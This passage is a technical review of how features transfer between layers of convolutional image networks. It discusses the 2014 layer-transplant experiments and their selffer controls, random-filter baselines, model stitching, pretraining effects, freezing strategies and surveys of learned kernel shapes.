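$$a(\text{baseB}) - a(\text{AnB}) = \big[a(\text{baseB}) - a(\text{BnB})\big] + \big[a(\text{BnB}) - a(\text{AnB})\big].$$

The drop in accuracy from baseB to the selffer network is the loss from broken co-adaptation, and the further drop to the transfer network is the loss from specificity. For example, if baseB reached 62%, the selffer network 59% and the transfer network 57% (invented numbers), the transplant would lower accuracy by 5 points, 3 from broken co-adaptation and 2 from specificity. Without the selffer network, all 5 points would look like evidence of specialised features.

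The subtraction assumes that new upper layers are equally hard to train on A's features and on B's. If A's features contain everything that B requires but are harder to learn from, the subtraction counts the extra difficulty as specificity. Good upper layers are certain to exist for BnB, but they may not exist for AnB.

### Layer by layer on similar tasks

The base networks reached 62.5% accuracy on their 500 classes. The same architecture reached 57.5% on all 1,000 classes, where there are twice as many ways to be wrong. With frozen layers, Yosinski and colleagues found the following pattern:

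| Last copied layer | Selffer network (BnB) | Transfer network (AnB) | Main source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | As good as baseB | Almost as good as baseB | Hardly any loss |
| 3 | Worse | Slightly worse | Co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | Worst results | Clearly worse | Co-adaptation |
| 6 | Nearly back to baseB | Clearly worse | Specificity |
| 7 | Nearly back to baseB | About 8 points worse | Specificity |

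Layer 1 transfers very well, which is unsurprising because first layers are so similar across networks. The result for layer 2 was harder to predict, because its filters combine the outputs of layer 1 and could have done so in ways that suit only one set of classes.

The dip in the selffer networks was unexpected. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the recovery at layers 6 and 7 to how little is left to relearn. At n = 7, training has to find only the output layer, and a single layer of this kind has no poor local solutions where training could get stuck. The number of layers to relearn can't be the whole explanation, however, since at n = 1 seven layers must be relearned and performance doesn't drop. The middle seems to be the worst place to split the network because the copied layers depend in intricate ways on the layers above, and several of those layers still have to be learned from scratch.

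The fine-tuned selffer networks support this account. When training could change the copied layers as well as the new ones, accuracy was close to that of baseB wherever the network was cut. Training could therefore find good solutions as long as it could adjust the layers on both sides of the cut.

### The gain from fine-tuning

The fine-tuned transfer networks did better than networks trained on B alone. Since each point took so long to compute, Yosinski and colleagues averaged the gains over ranges of n:

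| Number of layers copied | Gain over baseB | Gain over fine-tuned selffer (BnB⁺) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 to 7 | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 to 7 | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |

People usually start from a pretrained network when they have few images of their own, because a large network trained from scratch on so few would overfit, meaning it would learn accidental details of those images. In this experiment, starting from layers trained on other classes helped even though the new task had 645,000 images.

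Most of AnB⁺'s gain over baseB must come from having trained on A rather than from longer training. AnB⁺ and BnB⁺ networks both train for 900,000 steps in total, twice as many as baseB, but the differences between the two columns of the table show that BnB⁺ beat baseB by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the effects of seeing A's images linger through all the later training, which is plausible, since an AnB⁺ network has seen about twice as many different photographs as the others.

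The gain was largest when at least five layers were copied from A. Layers 6 and 7 look specific to A when they are frozen, but copying them did no harm, and probably helped a little, when they could keep learning. The frozen and trainable results would therefore lead to different choices about which layers to copy.

A benefit from pretraining doesn't always mean that the second task reuses features from the first. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a CNN with six convolutional layers to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 pictures, then gave it new, unrelated random labels. After a warm-up of about five epochs (passes through the training images), each further epoch on the old labels shortened training on the new ones by roughly one epoch. Pretraining on pictures made of random pixels also sped up the later training, and over a certain range each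 epoch of pretraining shortened it by more than one epoch.

Part of this benefit came from the size of the weights. In the final layer, weights had grown about 24-fold during pretraining on random labels, and larger weights produce larger updates. When Yu and Guth kept only that layer's pretrained weights and scaled them back to their original size, the benefit disappeared. The benefit from the convolutional layers remained after the same rescaling, and Yu and Guth traced some of it to correlations among the weights.

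Weight size is a less likely explanation for the 2014 gain. The transfer networks always had a new final layer, the layers copied from baseB had also been fully trained, and the gain was in accuracy on new images rather than in speed. The fine-tuned selffer control therefore rules out more than the effect of longer training, which it was designed to test. It doesn't show which of A's features survived, or whether any single filter kept its function.

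### Man-made and natural classes

If a layer's generality depends on the pair of tasks, performance should drop more when layers are transplanted between less similar tasks. To test this, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet a second time, putting man-made things in A and natural things in B.

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Yosinski and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 classes lie below each word. "Artifact" covers 522 and "organism" covers 410, with no overlap. They placed the remaining 68 by hand, putting pizza and bagels with the man-made things and volcanoes and strawberries with the natural ones. This gave 551 man-made classes and 449 natural ones. When a reviewer objected that they had divided the classes manually, Yosinski and colleagues replied that these were the only two large, non-overlapping groups in the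 hierarchy, and that they had real influence only over the remaining 68 classes.

The experiment compared each transplanted network with the base network trained on the same target task, since accuracy was higher on the natural classes, perhaps only because there were fewer of them. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25 points when the classes were divided into natural and man-made, compared with 8 points when they were divided randomly into more similar tasks. The gap between similar and dissimilar tasks widened as more layers were transplanted.

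One would expect this if the upper layers discard information that their own task doesn't require. Training a network only to sort man-made objects does little to make it preserve the differences between two kinds of beetle, and a classifier trained on its seventh layer can't recover what earlier layers have discarded.

This result has weaker controls than the main experiment. Yosinski and colleagues report no selffer networks for this division, so the results don't separate co-adaptation from specificity in the middle layers. At layer 7, the random division showed almost no loss from co-adaptation. If that also holds here, nearly all of the 25 points come from specificity. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that fine-tuned networks are missing too, so we don't know whether a network for natural things would gain or lose from starting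 with layers trained on man-made ones.

### Random filters as a lower limit

The 25-point loss needs to be compared with the result for untrained layers. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues found that small networks with random filters did almost as well as networks with learned ones on Caltech-101, a small collection of object photographs. If random filters worked as well in AlexNet, a successful transplant would be weak evidence that the transferred features were useful.

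Yosinski and colleagues gave the first n layers random weights and trained only the layers above. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more. Even layers transplanted from a dissimilar task did much better than random ones, so they must have contained something useful that random weights lack.

The collapse is harder to interpret, because with three random layers the training loss failed to converge. Yosinski and colleagues warned that other settings might work much better, and another of their experiments supports this warning. They suspected that learned filters had lost their advantage in 2009 because the networks overfitted the small dataset, so they trained complete AlexNets on reduced versions of ImageNet to measure overfitting. Accuracy was 55.2% with up to 1,300 images per class, 54.1% with 1,000 and 38.4% with 250. The small rise from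 1,000 to 1,300 suggested that AlexNet didn't overfit severely on the full set. But with 100 images per class, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, and Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to poor convergence. All the filters in that network could learn, so chance-level accuracy in this setup can result from failed training, regardless of what the filters were capable of.

Later experiments with random filters went better. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) used wide layers of random filters with batch normalisation, which removes the need to tune the filters' scale. On CIFAR-10, the gap between random and learned filters grew with depth but never came close to a collapse:

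| Convolutional layers | Random filters | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 89.3% |

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) left every weight of a deep ResNet at its random starting value and trained only the numbers that batch normalisation uses to scale and shift each unit. On ImageNet, the network's top five guesses included the right label for 32% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Part of the improvement came from switching off about a third of the random features.

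Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze only the spatial filters at random values and let the 1×1 layers learn. Most of the networks that they trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50, lost between 3 and 8 points compared with normal training. ResNet-18 lost 35. The difference is that ResNet-50 has 1×1 layers after its spatial ones, and these can build new filters out of random ones. For a single input channel X,

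$$\sum_j w_j \, (K_j * X) = \Big(\sum_j w_j K_j\Big) * X,$$

so a weighted sum of feature maps is the same as the feature map of one combined kernel. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights, and nine random kernels are almost always enough to produce any other 3×3 kernel, including a perfect edge detector. Activation functions and normalisation between the layers make this only approximate in practice.

AlexNet has no 1×1 layers, so the layers above its random filters have to learn to mix channels and detect spatial patterns at the same time. It also lacks batch normalisation to keep the signals at a workable scale. The 2014 collapse therefore applies to random filters in that architecture with those settings. Random filters are still a relevant baseline for the transplants, which used the same network, but they probably make the advantage of learned layers look larger than it would in a network better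 suited to random filters.

### What the score for a layer covers

The experiment assigns a score to each layer, but each score measures that layer together with all the layers below it. A5B contains all of baseA's first five layers, because a layer-5 filter is not useful without the inputs it was trained on. If A5B performs badly, the cause may be layer 5, the layers below it, or their combined effect.

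A network's accuracy also doesn't show how useful each transferred filter is. Suppose that 300 of the 384 filters in layer 4 are useful for B and the other 84 are useful only for A. The upper layers can learn near-zero weights for the outputs of those 84, and the network may be almost as accurate as baseB. A layer in which every filter is moderately useful could give the same result. High accuracy means that the layer as a whole supplies enough information for B, but it doesn't show whether any given filter would work without the filters it was trained with.

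Copying more layers also leaves fewer that can adapt. At n = 3, five layers can adjust to the copied features, while at n = 7 only the output layer can. Features that were equally ill-suited to B at both depths would therefore reduce accuracy more at n = 7. The selffer control doesn't correct for this, because its copied features already suit B and need no reworking. Some of the growing accuracy loss in the upper layers may therefore reflect how few layers were left to compensate.

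The evidence is also limited in quantity. All the networks were AlexNets, and each took 9.5 days to train on one graphics processor. A complete set for one random division has 2 base networks and 56 rebuilt ones, which take about 550 processor-days to train. Yosinski and colleagues used four random divisions but had few results for each layer. They argue that repeated runs would probably agree, because layers 5, 6 and 7 gave almost identical results from different random starting weights. This reasonably supports the broad pattern, but it can't show whether two neighbouring layers differ by half a point.

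### The textbook rule

People usually summarise these findings as the rule that early layers are general and late layers are specific. In slides for a Harvard course, Protopapas, Glickman and Tanner teach students to adapt a pretrained network by changing its later layers, because the earlier ones learn low-level features. *FTA-FTL* (2025) uses the rule to justify building a rock-type classifier on the early layers of a pretrained CNN, and *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) uses a version of it to explain why freezing lower layers can save computation. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) identify the 2014 experiment as the source of the belief that deep filters are specialised.

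The rule is right about the first two layers and the output layer, but for the layers between them it does not account for the selffer control. In the random division, most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 came from co-adaptation. Specificity was the main cause only at layers 6 and 7, which are fully connected and have no convolutional filters. The main experiment is therefore mostly evidence that late convolutional filters are hard to separate from their neighbours, and only weak evidence that they are specialised. The division into man-made and natural classes may provide better evidence of specialised filters, but without selffer networks it is impossible to say how much.

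The late layers were specific to their original classes only in a relative sense. A network whose seven frozen layers had never been trained on any of the 500 target classes still reached about 54.5% accuracy, which is 87% of the base network's accuracy, compared with 0.2% for chance. The late layers evidently contained much that was useful for new classes, at least when those classes were similar to the old ones.

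*Deep transfer learning for image classification* reports that many practitioners also adopted the 2014 training settings and the finding that copying more layers works better. The survey describes a later study that repeated the random-division experiment with smaller target datasets and tuned settings, where copying more layers was no longer generally better. With only 10 images per class, better choices raised average accuracy from 20.9% to 30.1%, and the usual practice of copying everything except the output layer was never the best option.

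The effect of depth may also differ in other architectures. Babaiee and colleagues found much smaller losses when they repeated the transplant between man-made and natural categories with a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt. *Losing the name before the box* (2026), a study of object detectors, found that training fewer layers does less damage to a network's existing abilities in some architectures but not in others.

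## Later transplant experiments on whole layers

The accuracy losses reported in 2014 were all measured on AlexNet, whose last two hidden layers are fully connected. Babaiee and colleagues repeated the harder transplant, from man-made to natural classes, with ResNets trained by modern methods. When they copied all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 from the man-made network and froze them, the network kept 92.5% of its accuracy on the natural classes. At that rate, a network that scored 80% on its own would score 74% after the transplant, a loss of 6 points. AlexNet lost 25 points when only its output layer could learn.

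The ResNet plots, like the 2014 results for these classes, include no selffer networks. If co-adaptation lowers performance as little at the last step as it did in AlexNet, the missing 7.5% is mostly due to specificity, and ResNet-50's late convolutional layers are far less specialised than the 2014 result suggests.

The smaller ResNets, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, performed similarly to the 2014 network, while ResNet-50, 101 and 152 did substantially better. Babaiee and colleagues infer that skip connections can't be the main reason for the good transfer, because the small ResNets have them too. They also argue that if specialisation were inherent in CNNs, deeper and more accurate networks should show more of it, but they show less.

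The second argument is weaker because the networks differ in more than depth. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 pass 512 values to the output layer, while the three larger networks pass 2,048. The networks that transferred well therefore give a new classifier four times as many features.

Width did affect generality in networks trained to solve a differential equation. In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) trained small networks with four fully connected hidden layers to compute the electric potential around a charge in a square, with each network trained for one position of the charge. They called a layer general if it was as similar between networks trained for different positions as between networks trained for the same position from different random starts. The first layer was the most general and later ones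 were progressively more specific, and transplants like those of 2014 showed the same trends. But as the networks grew from narrow to medium width, the third layer went from highly specific to quite general. The order found in 2014 is therefore not limited to networks trained on photographs, but the depth at which layers become specific can change with width.

### Freezing from the top down

Babaiee and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse on a ResNet-18, freezing the layers from the last down to layer n and training the earlier ones. Interpreted in the same way as the 2014 results, the outcome would mean that late layers are general and early layers are specialised. They present this as a paradox that discredits that reasoning, not as a discovery about early layers.

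The paradox is easier to see if we write the network as g(f(x)), where f is the lower part and g the upper part. With subscript A for the parts copied from the old network, the two experiments look for

$$\min_g L(g \circ f_A) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_f L(g_A \circ f),$$

where L is the loss on the new task. On the left, the new upper layers have to work with whatever $f_A$ passes on, and can't recover anything it has discarded. On the right, the new lower layers see every pixel and can learn to send $g_A$ whatever inputs produce the right answers. Suppose a frozen late unit used to fire for wheels below windows. The retrained layers could send it signals for legs below fur, and it would then help to recognise dogs. Its weights would be the same, but it would no longer detect vehicles.

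Accuracy after freezing therefore depends on both the frozen layers and how well the trainable layers can compensate. Freezing more layers leaves fewer to compensate, so comparisons between depths are unreliable in both directions. Comparisons between sources at the same depth are more reliable because the same number of layers can learn in each case. AlexNet's accuracy fell more with dissimilar classes than with similar ones, which is still evidence of specificity.

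### Stitching two trained networks together

Another way to avoid the problem is to train almost nothing. In model stitching, a researcher takes the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, freezes both, and trains only a small layer between them. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method. They put lower layers from three other networks under the upper layers of an AlexNet and trained a linear stitch on ImageNet images. The table shows how many points of ImageNet accuracy each combination lost compared with the intact AlexNet, which was right 57% of the time:

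| Cut after layer | Lower layers trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 22 | 9 |

Without a trained stitch, the error was above 99%, because the channels of one network mean nothing to the next layer of another.

The ImageNet column lacks the mid-network dip and recovery seen in the selffer networks of 2014. This fits Yosinski and colleagues' explanation of the dip, because the upper layers here were already trained and did not need to be relearned. The Places column adds a controlled estimate of how specific the late convolutional layers are, which the 2014 experiment did not provide. At layer 5, changing only the network led to a drop of 7 points, while changing both the network and its training images led to a drop of 22. The extra 15 points suggest that the fifth layer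 of a scene network lacks some of the information needed to recognize ImageNet classes, at least in a form that a linear stitch can extract.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, made the method into a general measure. For lower layers from network B and upper layers from network A, they define the stitching penalty at layer ℓ as

$$\min_{s} L(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le \ell}) - L(A),$$

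where s is the stitch, in their CNNs a 1×1 convolution with batch normalisation on either side. Since it can only mix channels, the stitch can't learn much by itself.

Bansal and colleagues found that stitching added little error almost everywhere. Networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts could be stitched at every layer with at most 3 points of extra error. On ImageNet, joining the lower layers of ResNet-50s trained without labels to the upper layers of one trained with labels added up to 5 points. Replacing the lower layers of a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with those of a network trained on 25,000 improved its performance. Lower layers from a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well as those from a network trained on all ten classes, but only in the first half of the network.

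As a control, they stitched untrained lower layers to a trained upper part. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, which shows that the stitch couldn't learn the task on its own.

### Success without shared filters

A low penalty doesn't imply that the two networks have matching filters. If one network's activations are a rotated version of the other's, a 1×1 stitch can undo the rotation exactly, even if no unit in one network resembles any unit in the other. Bansal and colleagues note that researchers can choose the kind of stitch to suit their question. A stitch that could only reorder channels would be a much stricter test of single filters, but the low penalties above come from stitches that could mix channels freely.

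Two networks can even be compatible without having learned about the same things. Suppose the lower layers of an image classifier send all cats near (1, 0) and all trucks near (0, 1). The upper layers of a birdsong classifier label (3, 1) as an owl and (0, 2) as a wren. The stitch

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends (1, 0) to (3, 1) and (0, 1) to (0, 2). If we agree to count "owl" as the answer for cats and "wren" as the answer for trucks, the stitched network works perfectly. It only needs the lower layers to group the images by class.

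*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) reports almost exactly this experiment. Smith and colleagues matched ten ImageNet classes to ten bird species and used the upper part of a birdsong network to classify the images. Accuracy was 88.4% with the stitch just before the output layer, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own recordings. Accuracy was poor with the stitch at the earliest layers, falling to 15.4% before the first block. Smith and colleagues also replaced the lower layers with random noise that formed one cluster per class. When they stitched this noise into an ImageNet ResNet-50 before the third block or later, accuracy was at least 96.6%, compared with 76.1% for the intact network on real photographs.

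These tests assign new meanings to the upper network's outputs, which Bansal and colleagues' experiments didn't do, but Smith and colleagues found the same weakness in the original setting. They made a set of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own background colour, so a network could identify it by either shape or colour. They then stitched lower layers that had learned to use colour to upper layers that had learned to use shape. At every layer where they made the join, the combination was more accurate than the shape network itself. To rule out the possibility that shape information had passed through the colour network, they trained and tested a stitch on plain coloured squares with no digits. It still reached 100% accuracy with the upper layers of a network trained on grey digits.

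Bansal and colleagues' control with untrained layers doesn't answer this objection, because untrained layers don't group images by class. Clustering may also explain an odd result by Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) in *Model Stitching*. They stitched every block of 16 small CIFAR-10 ResNets to every block of the others and expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps its neighbours. Instead, late layers also worked well when their output was fed into much earlier points in other networks. They suspected that the stitch produced unnatural activations that happened to trigger the right answers, but their numerical test didn't confirm this. They also considered that late layers might keep more detail about the image than people assume.

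Results depend heavily on how one trains the stitch. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes training it on the task's labels from direct matching, which fits it to reproduce the activations that the upper network normally receives. Lenc and Vedaldi had already found a difference between the two methods when they trained linear maps to correct for upside-down photographs. From the third layer on, maps fitted to labels reproduced the activations less closely than maps fitted to activations, but gave a much lower classification error. A stitch trained on labels can evidently produce correct classifications by giving the upper network activations unlike those it normally receives.

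*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tries to repair the method by adding a test of backward compatibility to the usual forward one, and reports that this substantially reduces the problem of stitches relying on clues that neither network had learned to use. For now, high penalties are also ambiguous, because the stitch may have failed to train. Bansal and colleagues' low penalties show that separately trained layers are compatible enough to exchange, but they are poor evidence that the layers contain the same filters.

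### What pretraining passes on

Stitching and frozen transplants both test whether old layers still work. In practice, people usually fine-tune those layers, and some of the benefit may then have nothing to do with what the filters detect. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this by cutting each image in the new task into square blocks and shuffling them at random. Large blocks preserve parts of objects, while smaller ones preserve only scraps of texture. With single-pixel blocks, only the collection of pixel values remains, so an edge filter learned on ImageNet has no real edges to detect.

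They compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks that started from random weights, on photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. For accuracies $a_P$ with pretraining and $a_R$ without, they computed the relative advantage

$$\frac{a_P - a_R}{a_P}.$$

For photographs and clip art, the advantage shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if it came from reusing features. For the line drawings, it did not shrink. Networks with random starting weights learned much more slowly as the blocks got smaller, while pretrained networks learned at roughly the same speed on all the versions.

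Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that pretraining passes on both features and "low-level statistics" of the data. The shuffling experiment shows that some of the benefit remains when visual features can't help, but it is weaker evidence that low-level statistics provide that benefit. The size of the pretrained weights could also explain a faster start, as it partly did in Yu and Guth's experiments with random labels.

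Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, examined weight size in medical imaging, where starting from ImageNet weights was standard practice. Their main test was to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They scored networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one:

| Network | All images, random start | All images, pretrained | 5,000 images, random start | 5,000 images, pretrained |
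|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Small CNN (8.5 million weights) | 96.2% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.9% |

Pretraining made hardly any difference to accuracy with the full set of images. With only 5,000 images, it helped the ResNet-50 but did little for a simpler network about a third of its size, which was more accurate than the ResNet-50 when both started from random weights. Some of the apparent benefit of pretraining therefore came from making up for the ResNet-50 being too large for the task.

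In these experiments, pretraining improved accuracy little but made learning faster. Raghu and colleagues found that large gains in speed remained when they discarded the pretrained features and kept only the scale of the weights, so the scale itself speeds up learning.

Pictures of first-layer filters show that a small CNN trained from random weights on retina photographs did not learn Gabor filters. When the network started with Gabor filters learned on ImageNet, training erased some of them. Gabor filters transfer well between tasks that involve ordinary photographs, but a task that depends on small red dots may not need them.

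Both studies found most of the real reuse in the early layers. For chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues compared each layer of a ResNet-50 before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score on which 1 means that the layer arranges the images in the same way. The score fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last group of layers. Raghu and colleagues found reuse mainly in the lowest two layers or groups of layers. But they also showed that the lowest layers of large networks barely change during training even when they start from random weights. So a layer can stay close to its starting point because it didn't need to change, and its similarity alone doesn't prove that its old features were useful.

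*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found that networks trained on more images from the new domain switch from reusing features to adapting them at an earlier layer. A layer that looks general with a thousand images may therefore be replaceable with a hundred thousand.

### Late layers that compress

If late layers do transfer badly, one reason may be that they discard information. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) proposes that sufficiently large networks split into two groups of layers during training. The lower group, the extractor, produces activations from which a linear classifier can already separate the classes. The upper group, the tunnel, compresses these activations, which makes the network worse on images from outside its training distribution. The split appears early in training and persists.

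Compression can leave accuracy on one task unchanged while removing information that another task needs. Suppose the extractor gives new cars the activations (1, 1), old cars (1, -1), adult dogs (-1, 1) and puppies (-1, -1). The first number is enough to separate cars from dogs, so if the tunnel sets the second number to zero, accuracy on that task stays at 100%. But a new classifier placed above the tunnel can no longer tell puppies from adult dogs, while one placed below it could do so perfectly.

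A tunnel layer may detect nothing new and hurt transfer only by removing distinctions, whereas a specialised filter, such as a unit for car wheels, is specific because it detects something the new task doesn't involve. Skipping the tunnel layers would avoid this loss, while fine-tuning more of them would at best restore what they removed.

ResNet-152 kept far more of its accuracy after the transplants than ResNet-18 did, which doesn't fit the simple version of the tunnel idea, that larger networks always have longer and more harmful tunnels. Half of ImageNet may be too demanding a task to leave many layers spare, since what counts as "sufficiently large" presumably depends on the task. The transplants may also be too mild a test, because they changed the classes but not the type of image. They don't settle either possibility, because Babaiee and colleagues didn't measure how much each layer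 compressed its input.

### How many layers to freeze

The textbook advice for a small dataset is to freeze the early layers and train the rest. McDaniel, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *The Gait Signature of Frailty*, tested it by adapting networks that recognise people by their walk to judge how frail older people are. One of the networks, DeepGaitV2, is purely convolutional. The table gives its AUC and its kappa, which measures agreement with the clinical categories beyond what chance would produce:

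| Frozen layers | AUC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | 0.579 |
| First | 0.779 | 0.523 |
| First two | 0.761 | 0.566 |
| First three | 0.741 | 0.495 |
| First four | 0.746 | 0.531 |
| All five | 0.696 | 0.441 |

McDaniel and colleagues conclude that freezing a little works better than freezing nothing or everything. Freezing everything came last on both measures, which is clear evidence against it. Freezing one layer gave the best AUC, but its advantage is doubtful because full fine-tuning gave the best kappa and each test group contained only 13 or 14 people. The AUCs varied by 0.03 to 0.06 between groups, about as much as most of the differences in the table.

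The frozen layers can also be at both ends of the network. Bansal and colleagues trained the first three and last three layers of a CIFAR-10 network, about half its layers, on only 5,000 images. They then froze those layers and trained the middle ones on the full dataset. The resulting accuracy was within 2 percentage points of a normally trained network's. The middle layers seem to need the most data, a pattern that a rule based on counting layers from the input would not capture.

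Freezing is also supposed to protect what a network already knows. A September 2026 study, *Losing the name before the box*, tested this in four object detectors, networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. It fine-tuned each detector on one or two small datasets, tabletop-22 and cardd-22, at several stages from training only the last parts to training everything. Then it checked how many objects outside the new classes still received a box with an IoU of at least 0.7. The table shows the change in percentage points, leaving out stages that couldn't have affected this measure:

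| Detector and dataset | Fewest parts trained | Worst stage | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, tabletop-22 | -6.9 | -17.7 | -17.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, cardd-22 | -37.0 | -37.0 | -30.1 |
| YOLOX, tabletop-22 | 0.0 | -12.9 | -12.9 |
| YOLOX, cardd-22 | -8.1 | -23.8 | -23.8 |
| OWLv2, tabletop-22 | -0.7 | -52.2 | -52.2 |
| RF-DETR, tabletop-22 | -2.0 | -10.4 | -5.1 |
| RF-DETR, cardd-22 | -6.9 | -43.6 | -12.0 |

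In YOLOX and OWLv2, training more of the network always did more damage. In RF-DETR, the damage peaked at an intermediate stage, and training the whole network was one of the less damaging options. Faster R-CNN followed one pattern on tabletop-22 and the opposite on cardd-22. How the options rank by damage depends on the architecture and, in at least one case, on the dataset.

These results are limited evidence about filters. RF-DETR and OWLv2 are built on transformers, so among the convolutional detectors only Faster R-CNN on cardd-22 breaks the expected order. RF-DETR's 43.6-point loss also comes from a stage in which it hardly learned the new task. The study measured how well detectors kept an old ability, while the 2014 experiment measured how well old layers served a new task.

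The Faster R-CNN result does resemble fragile co-adaptation. The damage was greatest when the part that proposes boxes adapted alone to frozen features, and training the features along with it reduced the loss by about 7 points. *Losing the name before the box* suggests that a part adapting alone may distort more than one whose inputs can change with it, but didn't test this. It recommends fine-tuning at each stage, discarding the runs that failed to learn the new task, and comparing the rest on both new and old abilities. For datasets of this size, each stage takes about half an hour on one graphics processor.

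## Spatial kernels shared across layers and networks

The transplants in the last two sections moved whole layers, so a failure in the new network could come from either a layer's kernels or its way of mixing channels. To separate the two, researchers have compared kernel shapes across many trained networks and transplanted kernels while letting the new network relearn how to mix its channels.

### A billion trained kernels

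For the largest survey, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected the 3×3 kernels from the standard convolutional layers of 647 trained networks. This gave them 1.46 billion kernels, from networks trained on 71 datasets for 11 tasks. They divided each kernel by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape counted, and used principal component analysis to find the nine patterns that best account for the differences between kernels. Any 3×3 kernel is the average kernel plus a weighted sum of these patterns, so nine histograms of weights can describe a whole group of kernels. The difference between two groups P and Q is

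$$D(P, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} v_i \, \big[ KL(P_i \,\|\, Q_i) + KL(Q_i \,\|\, P_i) \big],$$

where $v_i$ is the share of the variation that pattern i accounts for. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 for identical histograms and grows as they diverge.

A network's task made little difference to its kernels, except in GAN discriminators, which learn to tell generated images from real ones. Their kernels looked almost random. The subject of the training images also made little difference, and medical images were the main exception. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute this exception to layers full of near-zero kernels, which they take as a sign that a network is too large for its task. But when they removed such layers from the comparison, they found no clear link between these layers and the differences.

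Depth had a more regular effect. Kernels differed more the further apart their layers were, and those in the last tenth of a network were the most distinctive. Classification networks differed from one another most in their first and last layers. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore doubt the standard advice to freeze early layers. But the database contains only 3×3 kernels, so it leaves out large first-layer kernels like AlexNet's.

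They also conclude that pretraining can work on almost any dataset that is large and varied enough. The survey alone can't establish this, because D doesn't depend on where each kernel sits within a layer. Shuffling the kernels within a layer would leave every histogram unchanged, so D between the original and shuffled networks would be 0, but the shuffled network would no longer work. A low D means that two networks use similar shapes in similar proportions, but they may still combine them into entirely different filters.

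### Recurring shapes in depthwise layers

Single kernels from standard convolutional layers seldom have a recognizable pattern. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) displayed random samples of these kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet and saw no structure in them. But in depthwise kernels from MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2, the same few shapes appeared at every depth.

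The most common shape has a strong centre and a weaker surround of the opposite sign. It resembles a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one) and responds to spots brighter or darker than their surroundings. Other kernels resemble the slopes of that function and respond to edges. A third family looks like small crosses.

To count these shapes, Babaiee and colleagues trained an autoencoder on more than a million 7×7 kernels. It compresses the 49 weights of each kernel to one number between 0 and 1, then tries to rebuild the kernel from that number. Moving the number gradually from 0 to 1 produces a continuous spectrum of shapes, in which they labelled ten by hand. A kernel counted as recognised if its cosine with some point on the spectrum was above 0.7, after subtracting the average weight. The results varied widely between architectures:

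| Network with 7×7 depthwise kernels | Kernels recognised |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, trained on the larger ImageNet | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Huge | 82% |
| HorNet-Tiny | 81% |
| MogaNet-Small | 79% |
| ConvMixer | 57% |

At a cosine of 0.7, the matching shape accounts for only about half of the variation among a kernel's weights (0.7² = 0.49), so the ten labels can miss a lot of detail. A cosine of 0.7 is still well beyond chance, since the cosine between a random 7×7 kernel and a fixed shape has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

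The layers share these shapes, but the proportions change with depth, which is consistent with the larger survey. In ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, centre-surround kernels dominate the early layers and crosses dominate the last one. EfficientNet-B4 has few crosses, but one of its middle layers learned many off-centre squares, which appeared again when Babaiee and colleagues retrained the network from two other random starts.

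Some of the differences probably come from what each layer does. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) reports that depthwise layers with a stride above 1, which shrink the feature map, usually learn kernels that resemble Gaussian blurs. Blurring before skipping positions is standard practice in signal processing because it stops fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns.

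### Shared patterns in standard layers

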